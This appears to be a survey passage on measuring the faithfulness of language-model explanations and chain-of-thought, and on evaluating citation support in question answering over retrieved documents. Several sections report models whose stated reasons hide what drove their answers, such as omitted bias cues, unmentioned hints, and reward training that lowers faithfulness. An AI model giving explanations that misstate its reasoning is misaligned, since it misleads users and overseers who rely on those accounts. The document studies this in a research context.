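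The researchers tested four versions of T5, a small language model, on three datasets. For each input, they tried 16 insertions from a trained editor and 16 random adjectives or adverbs. For up to 59% of the common-sense questions, at least one insertion changed the prediction but was missing from the explanation. The highest rates on the other two datasets were 37% and 52%.

These results come from a search for failures, so they don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use, as Atanasova and colleagues point out. Trying more insertions would probably find more failures. The rate also depends on how easily the model changes its prediction. A model that never did so would have a failure rate of 0%, however misleading its explanations were. Finally, an inserted word can change a prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input, though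 the researchers assume this is rare.

### Rebuilding the input

Their second test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the same prediction. In one example, the premise describes many people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model labels this neutral and explains, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The program turns the two statements in this explanation into a new premise, "People are talking", and a new hypothesis, "They are having a chat". The model now predicts entailment, so the explanation counts as unfaithful. A better reason would be that the premise gives no sign that the people work there.

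This approach needs explanations that follow a template, such as "Just because X does not mean Y". On the inference dataset, the researchers could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs, depending on the model. In the paper's table, at most 9.7% of all inputs failed the test (the text gives 14%), but that is about a quarter of the inputs they could rebuild for that model. On a dataset where they could rebuild every input, up to 40% failed.

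*WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) uses a similar idea to train a system that explains a classifier's diagnoses from chest X-rays. An image generator draws an X-ray from the explanation, and training rewards explanations whose images produce similar internal features in the classifier and the same diagnosis as the original X-ray. The generator could weaken this check by filling in typical signs of a disease when the explanation only names it.

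### Consistent outputs and the inner process

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A model's answer and explanation could agree even if different internal processes produced them. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

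If so, failing a test is still informative. A full account of GPT-3.5's choice of nurse would have to mention gender, whatever happened inside the model. Passing proves less, as it does with the explanations that judges give for their verdicts, because a model might mention an inserted word only because it looks odd. Even a failure can mislead if the edit had an indirect effect or the rebuilt input distorted the explanation.

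Parcalabescu and Frank also ran existing tests on the same models and data. The table shows the percentage of 100 inference examples that passed each test, for two versions of Llama 2 7B. The first test applies to explanations written after the answer, and the others apply to a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer.

| Change | Passes if | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
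| Insert a word in the input | The explanation mentions it when the answer changes | 65 | 52 |
| Suggest an answer | The reasoning mentions the suggestion when it changes the answer | 1 | 38 |
| Cut the reasoning short | The answer changes | 53 | 27 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | The answer changes | 57 | 27 |
| Plant a mistake in the reasoning | The answer changes | 58 | 18 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | The answer stays the same | 47 | 71 |

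The base model does better on four tests and the chat model on two, partly because the tests measure different properties. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to reflect the decision process, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. A model that can answer without writing out its reasoning will often fail tests that cut or corrupt that reasoning, even if the reasoning describes the decision accurately.

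*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that reasonable criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders when those explanations score or select parts of the input. Suppose a model's score for refusing a loan starts at 0.1. The model adds 0.6 if the applicant has missed payments, high debt or both, and 0.2 for a short time in the current job. An applicant with all three problems scores 0.9.

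One explanation names the missed payments and another names the short time in the job. Sufficiency measures whether the named fact alone keeps the score high. The score is 0.7 with only the missed payments and 0.3 with only the short time in the job, so the first explanation does better. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls without the named fact. Removing the missed payments changes nothing, because the debt remains, while removing the short time in the job lowers the score to 0.7, so the second explanation does better on this measure.

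American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, so the choice of criterion has practical consequences. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's purpose has to justify that choice. An applicant looking for a single change that would lower the score needs the second explanation.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that does not require edited sentences. It compares how much each part of the input contributed to the model's answer with how much that part contributed to the explanation.

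It starts from Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let val(S) be the probability that the model gives to an output token when it sees only the input tokens in the set S. The Shapley value φⱼ of token j is a weighted average of

val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)

over all sets S of the other tokens. It is positive if the token makes the output more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Dividing by the total size of all the values gives a contribution ratio:

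rⱼ = φⱼ / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φ_N|).

When an output has several tokens, the method averages the ratios over them. This produces one list of contributions for the answer and another for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when they have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

In the example of the blue suit, the contributions might look like this (the numbers are invented).

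| Input word | Contribution to the answer | Contribution to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| tall | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| blue | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| suit | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The score is (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.1² + 0.7² + 0.2²), or 0.33. It is low because the answer depended mainly on "blue" and the explanation depended mainly on "tall".

CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's workings than a search for a missing word, but it doesn't check what the explanation states. The sentence "The colour of the suit made no difference" could depend heavily on the word "blue" and still score well. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency. On three of their tasks, the average scores of 11 models ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. GPT-2, the weakest model, had the highest average, on a task where its accuracy was no better than guessing. The method is also slow, taking about four minutes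 per example even though it estimates the values from a random sample of sets.

### Models with known reasons

Researchers normally can't check these tests against the truth, because they don't know the model's real reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, try to get around this by altering models so that their reasons are known. They alter one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good test should score the explanation "she is a researcher" above "she is a lawyer". They grade each test by the share of such pairs it orders correctly, where guessing would give 0.5.

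The table summarises the results for two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, on fact checking, object counting and multi-step reasoning. The averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Test | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.51–0.61 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.54 | 0.49–0.60 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.52 | 0.47–0.56 |
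| Plant a mistake | 0.48 | 0.41–0.58 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.48 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.46 | 0.27–0.82 |

None is reliably much better than guessing. The table leaves out a fourth task, on analogies, because the alterations seem to have failed there. The altered models usually assigned no higher probability to the explanations meant to be faithful than to the unfaithful ones.

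The word-insertion test's score of 0.000 on every task is probably less serious than it looks, because the formula counts ties as failures. The test gives only a pass or a fail, and neither prepared explanation is likely to mention a random inserted word, so the two usually tie. Counting ties as failures also explains much of the improvement when the researchers switched to graded results. On fact checking, the score on the test that replaces the reasoning with dots rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

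The known reasons are not completely certain either, because in the main experiments Zaman and Srivastava altered the models by putting the false fact in the prompt, and a model could still answer from its original knowledge. When they changed the models' weights instead, scores were lower overall.

### Measuring the effect of each fact

Matton and colleagues compare the facts that change a model's answers with the facts its explanations mention. A second language model lists the facts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them removed or changed. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version and measure how far the distribution of answers moves. They then calculate how often the explanations present each fact as a reason. They define faithfulness as the correlation between these two sets of numbers.

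In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the rich man checks the oven. The question is which man is generally incompetent.

| Fact | Effect, GPT-4o | Mentioned, GPT-4o | Effect, GPT-3.5 | Mentioned, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
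| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |

For GPT-4o, the correlation across these three rows is −0.5. The published estimate is −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. It differs from −0.5 because the method also uses information from other questions.

GPT-4o almost always answered that the question could not be determined and explained that the actions were ambiguous. When the question did not mention wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth was therefore part of why it declined to choose, perhaps because of safety training, but its explanations left this out. GPT-3.5 has a much better score, 0.72, but its omission may be worse, because it was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when the question described him as rich, and it never gave wealth as the reason.

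Across 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the intervals were too wide to rank them. Scores on 30 medical questions were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

Changing one fact at a time can miss a real reason. If either of two symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, removing one will not change the answer, so an explanation that names that symptom will look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes handles related facts badly.

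### Predicting what the model will do next

Explanations can leave things out and still be useful evidence about a model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. The observers are five other language models. Each sees the original question and answer, and predicts the next answer both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

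gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, the gain is 6/30, or 20%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanation contains information about its decision that an outsider could not infer from the answer.

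Some explanations also failed seriously. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would let four men die, and swerving, which would kill four women. It did nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

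Some wrong predictions may come from chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should allow for models answering the same question differently from run to run, but Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question. Matton's team collected 50, which accounts for this variation better but takes much more computation.

A prediction test must also avoid rewarding vagueness. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) turns each explanation into hypotheses about a model's behaviour and reports how many remain correct when the situation changes. An explanation that makes only a few simple claims may therefore get easier tests, so the benchmark also scores how informative each explanation is.

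### Rewriting and selecting explanations

A model with some access to its own reasons might be able to correct a bad explanation. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters revise their explanations three times. They measured the results with the word-insertion test, counting only cases where the insertion had changed the prediction.

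| Feedback before each revision | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|
| None (original explanation) | 54.8% |
| The model's written criticism | 47.6% |
| Five important words, chosen by the model | 37.2% |
| Five important words, chosen from its attention weights | 36.0% |

The improvement is hard to interpret, because the test only checks whether the explanation contains the inserted word. Feedback that lists important input words will often include that word, and the model can then add it without describing its decision any better. Explanations also grew longer with each revision, and an explanation that copied the whole input would always pass. Wang and Atanasova acknowledge that they used only one kind of test.

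*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also combines highlighted input words with written explanations. The thesis treats usefulness as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility and concludes that no single form of explanation is enough for every task.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, study whether explanations help when used in other prompts. They gave four models six solved examples with explanations written by people, by the same model or by another model. Explanations from people and from other models usually helped more than the model's own. Choosing the model's own explanations by their faithfulness scores raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the effect varied widely between tasks.

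One of their two faithfulness measures averages three parts. The first has the model write questions from the explanation and checks whether the explanation answers them. This part doesn't use the source or the original decision, so a clear but invented explanation can pass. The other measure rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model, reading it in a new session, switches to that answer. A switch shows that the text can change the model's answer, but not that the explanation describes the earlier decision.

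The two measures gave conflicting labels to about half the explanations. Some of that comes from the cut-off, since the first measure labels an explanation faithful only if its score is in the top quarter. If the second measure labelled three-quarters of them faithful, the two would have to disagree on at least half. A more basic problem is that the explanations justify decisions the model never made. The examples were questions it had got wrong, and the researchers had it write new explanations for the correct answers.

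### Reasoning written before the answer

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. Researchers often test whether this reasoning is faithful by giving the model a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the reasoning counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint.

Published rates of faithfulness vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and others in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation by Young in which the faithfulness of 12 open models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on size. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only hints that rely on a model's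 tendency to agree with people.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint may make reasoning incomplete without making it false. In their main experiments on three small models, the hint test rejected at least 80% of the reasoning. Other tests accepted many of the rejected cases, including over half of them for some models. But those tests measure whether the reasoning affects the answer, and reasoning can affect the answer while hiding the hint.

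They also sampled reasoning repeatedly. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, that figure would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A user who reads only one attempt would therefore usually not see the hint mentioned. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, more attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

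*RFEval* (2026) plants flawed reasoning instead of a hint. A model can pass by following the flaw to a wrong answer or by openly correcting it, but it fails if it silently switches to a different line of reasoning. Passing therefore doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct. According to *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), *RFEval* also found that training with rewards can make reasoning less faithful while accuracy holds steady.

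*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's layers while it writes. The method translates the internal values at each token into words, tracks how ideas move through the layers into the text, and trains a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning from these traces. This partly answers the objection that earlier tests looked only at outputs. However, the classifier learns from reasoning already labelled faithful or unfaithful, so it can be only as reliable as the test that supplied the labels.

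## What carries over to answering questions from documents

Most of the methods described so far assume that the source has already been chosen. A summariser receives its article, and a fact-checking explanation is based on a report that someone has selected. A system that answers questions usually has to find its source first, and it may find the wrong one.

Suppose a user asks who the mayor of London is, and the search returns the BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection. The article calls Boris Johnson the current mayor, so the answer "Boris Johnson" is fully supported, even though it has been wrong since May 2016. If the search also returns City Hall's report on its 2026 Remembrance service, the two sources support different answers. If it returns neither, the system should probably say that its documents don't contain the answer.

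An article being summarized can be outdated too, but a reader of the summary normally wants to know what that article says. Someone who asks a question usually wants the right answer, and the documents are a way to find and check it.

### Definitions of support

The "according to the source" test needs little change, because it already uses the earlier conversation to interpret a bare answer such as "25 years old".

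*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) applied the test to questions people had typed into Google. Each system had to return a short answer and one Wikipedia paragraph that supported it. Annotators saw the question and judged each answer for clarity and support, as in the AIS study. One question asks for the order of Marvel's Netflix shows, and the answer lists six titles. The paragraph gives the years of each show, but *Daredevil* and *Jessica Jones* both began in 2015, so the years establish only part of the order. Even short answers can therefore raise the earlier problem of how much a reader may infer from the source.

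*Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a rule for short answers. Passages support an answer a to a question q if they support the statement "the answer to q is a", which an entailment model can take as its hypothesis. In preliminary tests, having a language model rewrite the question and answer as a natural sentence worked no better than this fixed wording.

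A system may also decline to answer. The share of its answers that have support is then too easy to raise, because the system can answer only the easiest questions. Filice and colleagues therefore use two measures:

precision = supported answers given / answers given

recall = supported answers given / questions that the passages can answer.

If the passages can answer 80 of 100 questions, a system that gives 70 answers, 63 of them supported, has 90% precision and 79% recall. A system that gives only ten answers, all supported, has 100% precision but 12.5% recall.

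Questions make omissions easier to judge, because they give annotators some idea of what matters. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how one large evaluation judges them. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running series of evaluations supported by the US standards agency NIST. For one request, about the social impact of sport, language models drafted nine smaller topics, such as athletes' pay and changes in equipment, and people reviewed them. The organisers match key facts from relevant documents to these topics and measure how many of the facts an answer includes. They check support separately, by comparing each sentence with the document it cites.

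### Human judgments

Long answers with citations are harder to judge than short ones. In the 2024 TREC RAG track, each sentence of an answer could cite up to 20 passages. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, explain that the budget allowed assessors to check only each sentence's first cited passage. The assessors labelled that passage's support for the sentence as full, partial or none.

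One sentence in an answer about Taylor Swift said that John Mayer was 11 years older than her and that she felt taken advantage of. It cited three passages. The first gives their ages, and the assessor labelled its support as partial. The other two might have supported the second claim, but they could not count under this protocol.

Scoring citations also requires deciding how to count sentences that have none. Thakur and colleagues give a cited passage one point for full support and half a point for partial support. Their precision averages the points over the citations checked, and their recall averages them over all the sentences. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one without a citation has a precision of 1.5/2, or 0.75, and a recall of 1.5/3, or 0.50. The choice of measure can change which system looks better. One submission scored 0.70 for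 precision and 0.45 for recall, while another scored 0.65 for both.

The study also compared the assessors with GPT-4o, which labelled the same 10,907 pairs of sentences and passages. The assessors worked without help for 22 questions, and for another 14 they saw GPT-4o's label first.

| Support | Assessors without help | GPT-4o, same pairs | Assessors shown GPT-4o's label | GPT-4o, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
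| Full | 41% | 46% | 44% | 49% |
| Partial | 25% | 36% | 26% | 32% |
| None | 35% | 18% | 31% | 19% |

On the first set of questions, the assessors and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. Given how often each label was used, they would agree 34% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.33. Agreement rose to 72% when assessors could see GPT-4o's label, but some of that increase may be due to assessors deferring to GPT-4o.

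An independent reader later judged 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. For pairs from the first set, the reader agreed with GPT-4o on 51% and with the original assessor on 31%. If this reader was always right, and every label the assessor and GPT-4o shared was also right, GPT-4o's labels were about 78% accurate and the assessors' about 70%. One reader's judgments are weak evidence for Thakur and colleagues' suggestion that models could replace human judges. But the assessors clearly made careless mistakes, such as overlooking statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial" when a passage shared only a theme with the sentence.

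Labels are also hard to use if annotators had more evidence than the scorer. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, combined seven datasets of answers with human labels and examined 321 mistakes by GPT-3.5. They traced 26.8% of the mistakes to this mismatch. Annotators could read a whole web page, while the model received only the excerpts the annotators had copied from it. For example, one claim is that Kellie Pickler won a season of *Dancing with the Stars*, but the excerpt gives only the surname "Pickler".

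Some of these cases may be ordinary errors by the model. For example, annotators accepted a claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002, and they were probably right. The excerpt says that by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign 24 years earlier, which would be 2002. Li and colleagues consider the claim impossible to conclude from the excerpt.

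### Early tests of automatic scorers

Bohnet and colleagues compared their annotators' judgments with those of an 11-billion-parameter entailment model from the *TRUE* study. The table gives results for four of their systems, all from 2022. "Exact match" is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, regardless of which paragraph the system returned.

| System | Supported, people (%) | Supported, entailment model (%) | Exact match (%) |
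|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, then answers | 65.5 | 66.3 | 41.1 |
| Answers from memory, then searches | 55.6 | 53.9 | 49.5 |
| The same, with simpler search and fewer examples | 48.6 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Answers and names a web page, without searching | 46.0 | 41.5 | 50.1 |

Across all of Bohnet and colleagues' systems, the entailment model's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the human scores, compared with 0.45 for exact match. The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because the systems ranged from about a quarter of answers supported to about two-thirds, and a rough measure can rank systems that far apart. The model's score was nearly right for the first system but almost seven points too low for the third. Its scores matched human judgments much less well on single answers, and the researchers warn against relying on individual scores.

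They also used the entailment model to choose which paragraph a system returned. In human ratings, this raised the first system's support from 65.5% to 71.4%, but the selected paragraphs did worse than the model's scores would have predicted. A scorer that helps choose citations is therefore a poor way to evaluate them. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports that filtering citations raised support from 0.83 to 0.99 in a test whose automatic judge resembled the filter, while human scores for the methods in another test ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

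The same entailment model's accuracy varied widely across the datasets in AttributionBench. Half the claims in each dataset are supported, so guessing would be wrong half the time. Without further training, the model misjudged 15% of the claims from *Attributed Question Answering*, 19% from LFQA (long answers) and 45% from ExpertQA (answers to specialists' questions). GPT-4 did only slightly better on ExpertQA, misjudging 40% of the claims when it reasoned first.

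Training on entailment data helped, which is direct evidence that skills learned for other tasks carry over. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) had already trained small checkers on data from related tasks, but it cautioned that such data still differ from real answers. Further training on AttributionBench raised scores by an average of nine points on the datasets the benchmark drew from and by 4.6 points on others.

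Adding the question to the prompt did not help GPT-3.5, which sometimes rejected a supported claim because it didn't answer the question well. But a short answer still can't be checked without its question, so it seems safer to combine the two in one statement, as Filice and colleagues do. Asking GPT-3.5 to be stricter mostly replaced false acceptances with false rejections.

### Do the scorers transfer?

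In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested whether a scorer that works on one set of answers can be trusted on another. They ran eight scorers on 1,610 claims from four AttributionBench datasets and 2,150 claims from HAGRID, a separate set of long answers that cite short quotations.

Five of the scorers measure similarity. One counts shared words, two compare numerical representations of meaning, one combines both approaches, and the fifth is BERTScore. Two others are entailment models, trained on MNLI and on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and the last scorer is MiniCheck. The table gives AUROC, so a score of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

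| Scorer | AttributedQA (short answers) | LFQA (long answers) | Stanford-GenSearch (search engines) | ExpertQA | HAGRID (long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Meaning, MiniLM | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Meaning, MPNet | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Blend | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
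| Entailment, MNLI | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, FEVER | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The MNLI model was the best scorer on short answers but hardly better than guessing on LFQA, where BERTScore reached 0.91. The eight scorers rank in nearly opposite orders on the two datasets, with a Kendall's tau of −0.64. LFQA has only 168 claims, but the gap there between BERTScore and the MNLI model is unlikely to be due to chance, at 0.38 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.50.

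Long answers are not the whole problem, because the same MNLI model's score recovered to 0.80 on HAGRID, the highest of any scorer there. Long evidence is a more likely cause. The evidence averages 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA, and HAGRID's quotations are short. Doubling the amount of text the model could read made no difference, so the problem was not simply that the end of the evidence was cut off. Evidence length can't explain everything either, since the model scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA with evidence of similar length.

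Several entailment models still did reasonably well on LFQA. The FEVER model scored 0.72 and MiniCheck 0.85, and the larger entailment model that Li and colleagues tested classified about 81% of the claims correctly. BERTScore's lead over MiniCheck was within the margin of error. Counting shared words also worked well, which suggests that the unsupported claims in LFQA happen to be worded very differently from their evidence.

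Ding and colleagues measure each scorer's regret, the AUROC lost by using it instead of the best of the eight scorers on a given dataset. MiniCheck had the lowest average regret, 0.044, over the four AttributionBench datasets. They then tested an obvious rule of picking the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth.

| Dataset left out | Scorer picked | AUROC of the pick | Best AUROC available | Regret |
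|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | Entailment, MNLI | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The rule's average regret is 0.172, which is worse than using the MNLI model on every dataset. The picks in the last two rows are calculated from the published scores. The comparison with MiniCheck's 0.044 slightly favors MiniCheck, because we can identify it as the safest scorer only after seeing all four datasets. But MiniCheck also did well when Ding and colleagues repeated the test on eight datasets from LLM-AggreFact, with an average regret of 0.015. The MNLI model's AUROC in that test ranged from 0.49 to 0.95. MiniCheck is a reasonable default, but averages over a few datasets are a bad basis for choosing a scorer.

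These results concern single claims, and Ding and colleagues did not rank whole question-answering systems. A scorer with a mediocre AUROC might therefore still rank systems correctly, as the entailment model did in 2022. All the datasets are in English.

Judging support is also different from finding the right passage. In another test, scorers had to pick the passage that belonged to a question, and the pool included misleading passages with similar wording. A similarity scorer, which compares meanings, succeeded 93% of the time and an entailment model 59%. On short fact-checking claims the order reversed, with entailment models and MiniCheck scoring 0.81 to 0.89 and similarity scorers 0.60 to 0.63. A developer who has validated a scorer for search therefore knows little about how well it checks support.

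Answers are also harder to check against long documents. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a checker for a live question-answering service and found, in *Fast and Faithful*, that small models often miss evidence beyond their input limit and that checking documents in chunks often fails.

### The cost of a prompted judge

A prompted judge performed more consistently across datasets. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate support from 0 to 1 for 120 claims from each of the four AttributionBench datasets. Its AUROC was 0.92 on AttributedQA, 0.88 on LFQA, 0.79 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.73 on ExpertQA. The best of the eight scorers did slightly better on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch, but no other method exceeded 0.62 on ExpertQA.

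The judge cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers, and its answers could vary from run to run. It also returned no usable score for 72 of the 480 claims. Scoring each of these as a neutral 0.50 lowers the AUROCs by two or three points. But the test probably understates how well the judge can perform, because its output was limited to about a line, with no reasoning, and it was given at most 1,500 characters of evidence. The evidence in LFQA averages 321 words, which is longer than that.

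Model labels are not yet a safe substitute for human labels when validating a scorer. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 claims, their kappa was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people. Some of the human labels may be wrong, since the annotators had often seen more of the page, but agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right. In the TREC study, Llama 3.1 405B likewise agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the assessors.

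### Supported answers that are wrong

None of these scorers can tell whether the source itself is right. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that users of such systems care more about false claims than about unsupported ones. Their method, FRANQ, estimates the chance that a claim is true by treating supported and unsupported claims separately:

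P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the retrieved passages support the claim that a bicycle uses handlebars to steer, an 80% chance that the claim is true if they do, and a 90% chance that it is true if they don't. The overall chance that the claim is true is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90, or 89%, so FRANQ would probably accept it even though a strict support measure would reject it.

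FRANQ uses AlignScore to estimate support. For long answers, it bases the other two estimates on the probability that the answering model assigns to the claim's words. It calculates this probability with the passages for supported claims and without them for unsupported ones. FRANQ therefore relies on what the model learned in training, which a strict definition of support excludes.

The clearest result comes from a test with false sources. Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half the retrieved passages, then measured how well each method identified Llama 3B's wrong answers. On a scale where rejecting answers at random scores about 0, AlignScore by itself scored 0.21 with the original passages and −0.03 with the altered ones. AlignScore measures whether a passage supports an answer, so an answer that repeats a false passage correctly counts as supported. FRANQ scored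 0.48 with the altered passages, although the researchers had changed one of its components to suit this test.

On long answers, a version of FRANQ did best at rejecting false claims from each of the four models tested, but the best version varied by model. The three versions differ in how they adjust the estimates with labelled examples. The version that did best for two of the models scored below 0 for Llama 8B. A user would need labelled claims from the target model to choose a version, as with the scorers that Ding and colleagues tested.

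A measure of support can also depend on correctness without anyone noticing. Filice and colleagues define support by the passages alone, but in their experiments they count an answer as supported only if it matches a reference answer that the passages contain. They reason that each question has one right answer, so the passages can't support any other. The BBC article is a counterexample because it supports the answer that Boris Johnson is mayor. Bohnet and colleagues found other problems with reference answers, including that some were outdated and that some questions had several valid answers. The precision that Filice and colleagues report is therefore closer to the share of answers that are both right and supported.

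With that caveat, checking the answer after the model had written it worked better in these experiments than asking a model beforehand whether the passages contained an answer. The later check did better for all six models tested, by 0.2 to 4.2 points on a score that combines precision and recall. For the two largest models, simply telling the model to say when it didn't know came within about a point of the best method.

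The later check was also more useful for deciding when to ignore the passages. On biomedical questions, where the passages lacked the answer half the time, the system replaced answers that failed the check with answers from the model's memory. For Llama 70B, this raised accuracy by 10.4 points, compared with 7.4 when the check came first. The replacements aren't based on the passages, so a service that promises answers from a company's own files should decline to answer instead, even though this would lower its accuracy.

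### Error rates

Error rates carry over least well. A summariser's error rate measures how well it handles the text it is given, but a question-answering system's error rate also depends on the search for documents. When Bohnet and colleagues replaced simple word matching with a trained search model in one of their systems, keeping the other settings the same, the share of supported answers rose from 26.0% to 65.5%.

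The choice of citation affects how often answers are supported, even when the answers stay the same. In the systems that answered from memory, the language model wrote its answers before any search. One search method found supporting paragraphs for 47.8% of these answers and another for 55.6%, a difference that no test of the language model alone could have predicted.

A measure also makes different mistakes on different tasks. RAGTruth contains both summaries and answers by the same six models, with labels marking the words that the source does not support. In Godbole and Jia's test, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's estimates of the models' error rates were much further off for the answers than for the news summaries. An apparent difference between a model's summaries and its answers could therefore come entirely from the checker's errors.

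Support scores also depend on the judge. Counting partial support as half a point, assessors in the first part of the TREC study gave the cited passages 53% of the possible points, while GPT-4o gave them 64%. The two still ranked the 45 submissions similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

### Validating a measure on the target data

Ding and colleagues recommend deciding what a measure should detect, comparing several measures on labelled examples from the target data, and reporting which one was chosen, its uncertainty, and any items it failed to score.

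1. Write down what counts as support. Decide whether true additions are errors, how much a reader may infer, and whether a claim must rest on the passage it cites or on any retrieved passage. Label correctness and omissions separately.
2. Collect answers from the real system, with its own search step and documents. Include questions that the documents can't answer and questions on which they conflict or are out of date. Record when the system declines.
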